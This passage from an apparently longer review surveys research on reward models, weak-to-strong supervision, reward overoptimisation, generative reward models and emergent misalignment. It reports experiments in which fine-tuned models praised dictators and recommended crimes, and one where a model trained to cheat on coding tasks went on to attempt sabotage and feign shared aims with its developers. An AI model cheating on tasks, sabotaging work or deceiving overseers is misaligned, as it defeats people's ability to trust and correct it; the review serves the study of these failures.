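*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tests reward models that evaluate the steps of a mathematical solution. The researchers trained them only on problems from the three easier levels of a five-level collection, then used them to score solutions to harder problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on these scores solved 34.0 per cent of the MATH500 test. Using the scores to choose among 1,024 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model gave 52.5 per cent. MATH500 contains easy problems as well as hard ones, so neither figure measures success on the harder problems alone.

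In these experiments the labels were mostly right. A person who supervises a much more capable system will sometimes label its work wrongly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with small language models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model from the GPT-4 family on the results. To measure success they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

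PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor is the smaller model and the student is the larger one. The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60 per cent, the student's is 70 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied all of the supervisor's answers, including the errors, would recover none of it.

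| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of the methods tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | About 25% across the widest gap, often above 50% for the largest students | Up to nearly 80% with a confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across small gaps | Better with intermediate-sized models as steps |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | Still far from the ceiling |

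The confidence loss is an extra training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. It helps if the student's own predictions are often better than those labels. Results were weakest for reward modelling, the task closest to actual oversight.

Burns and colleagues argue that the labels only have to bring out what a strong model already knows, rather than teach it the task. In support, they report that the largest models did about as well on many tasks with five correct examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them.

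*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) derives the related result that the student's gain over its supervisor roughly equals its misfit to the supervisor's labels. For example, suppose the student's concepts allow only answers made of two equal numbers, like the first two pixels in the three-pixel dictionary. If the truth is (2, 2) and the supervisor's label is (3, 2), the closest answer to that label the student can give is (2.5, 2.5). The supervisor's squared error is 1 and the student's is 0.5, so the gain is 0.5. The misfit, which is the squared distance between the student's answer and the label, is also 0.5.

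However, if the truth is (2, 0), the student changes even a correct label to (1, 1), the same error the three-pixel dictionary made. A student's existing concepts can correct a supervisor's mistakes if those concepts can express the truth, but otherwise they can make the student replace a correct label with a wrong one.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, which they call pretraining leakage. Their models' pretraining data included many examples of people doing such tasks well, but no text demonstrates superhuman abilities in the same way. They also warn that human errors may become easier for future models to imitate, which would favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Their student models already learned some of the supervisor's errors. In reward modelling, stopping training at the best point would typically have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points,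 but finding that point required the correct labels.

*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found a similar limit in image recognition. Students recovered a notable part of the performance gap when the supervisor was already close to the ceiling, but little when the supervisor was far below it.

### Searching for high scores

A reward model also has to score unfamiliar answers when developers use it to train a language model, because the language model's answers gradually become less like those that people compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human judgements, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then selected answers that the smaller models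 scored highly and checked the gold scores.

The gold score first rose and then fell. The researchers tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the gain fades as d increases.

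Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Best-of-n then reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.2 and the gold score has fallen to about 1.16, even though the smaller reward model's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results with up to 60,000, so it is unlikely that the formula merely fit the data they already had.

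Part of the gap between the two scores is due to noise. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both Gaussian with variances V and W, then on average only a fraction V / (V + W) of the score's excess over the mean reflects true quality. This has the same form as the estimate in the three-pixel example. Noise makes true quality rise more slowly than the score, but in this simple model it can't make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may continue to favour length after it stops helping.

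Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. Fresh judgements should help more, because they add the new answers to the reward model's training data. If developers divide a distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the gold score will be higher by βd ln k, or about 2.8 for β = 0.2, d = 10 and k = 4. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same at every stage, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

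In this setup the gold model is correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out cases in which people misjudge what they want. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging quality. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not remove the decline.

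### Reward models that write out their judgements

A standard reward model outputs only a score. Many newer ones are generative, meaning they write an evaluation before giving a verdict. This may let them use more of what they learned in pretraining.

Some results support the idea. *RM-Distiller* (2026) compares a standard Bradley–Terry reward model with one that learned from a generative language model. On a test of known biases, the standard model relied on superficial patterns and did very badly, while the other was much more robust. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tests models that predict how well a partial attempt at a problem will turn out. On mathematics problems like those in training, a generative model had a modestly lower squared error than a standard one. On harder problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its error was less than half the standard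 model's.

Other gains are small or depend on the test. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained generative reward models in three specialist areas and tested them on ordinary chat. Its method scored 60.98 per cent on chat questions from the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 59.43 per cent before training and 58.14 per cent for ordinary training on all three areas together. In creative writing, it beat ordinary training by 5.3 points at picking the best of several answers but was 2.8 points worse at comparing two. Such benchmarks use fixed sets of answers, so a good score does not show that a reward model would stay accurate when another model is optimised to score highly on it.

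### Broad changes from narrow examples

Training can also generalise much further than developers intend. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers to unrelated questions, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Its answers were misaligned 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a wider set of 48. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

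The insecure code fits both a narrow lesson, to write such code, and a broad one, to behave like someone who means harm. The security course gives the code an innocent explanation, which removes much of the support for the broad lesson.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have since reproduced the effect in models of various families and sizes, even with fine-tuning methods that adjust very few weights. For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The exact rates are less dependable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that they change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment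 from a general loss of ability.

Several experiments suggest that narrow training draws on something the model already contains. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical responses, describing the speaker as reckless in one case and cautious in the other. From the differences in the model's activations, Nadaf identified a small set of directions that was similar across four unrelated topics. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

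This is strong causal evidence, but it concerns a single model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the intervention did not separate the broad lesson from the narrow one. Nadaf's fine-tuned models also did not reproduce the effect of the security course. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational version.

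The Qwen model had already learned to follow instructions, so the directions may not come from pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also examined models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. These models' activations in response to a question could predict how misaligned the answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. This makes an origin in pretraining more plausible, although prediction is weaker evidence than intervention.

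Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related effect in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat, and in other settings it also attempted sabotage and pretended to share its developers' aims. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts corrected its behaviour in chat but not when it acted as an agent. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the broader misalignment. As with the security course, the effect of the behaviour depended on what it implied about the model's intentions.

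### Concepts from pretraining

Reward models built on language models have coped fairly well with new subjects and somewhat harder problems, but much less well when a familiar cue and the intended concept pointed to different answers. The CoinRun agents failed to make a similar distinction, but for a different reason if Trinh and colleagues are right. The agents had no pretraining and apparently no representation of the coin, whereas the GENIES models could usually make the right distinction after a few hundred relevant examples.

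None of the language-model experiments removed a concept from the pretraining data, so they can't show whether human judgements could teach a reward model a value absent from that data. A direct test would resemble the OpenFold experiments on protein folds. Researchers would remove all text about some concept, pretrain a model on the rest, and then train it on a limited set of judgements that depend on the concept.

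Clymer and colleagues point out that language models can do well on all the tasks in their paper by imitating human judgement. They propose testing reward models on tasks where language models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text. Such tests would show whether oversight can generalise beyond human ability, but the models would still have learned the skill in pretraining.
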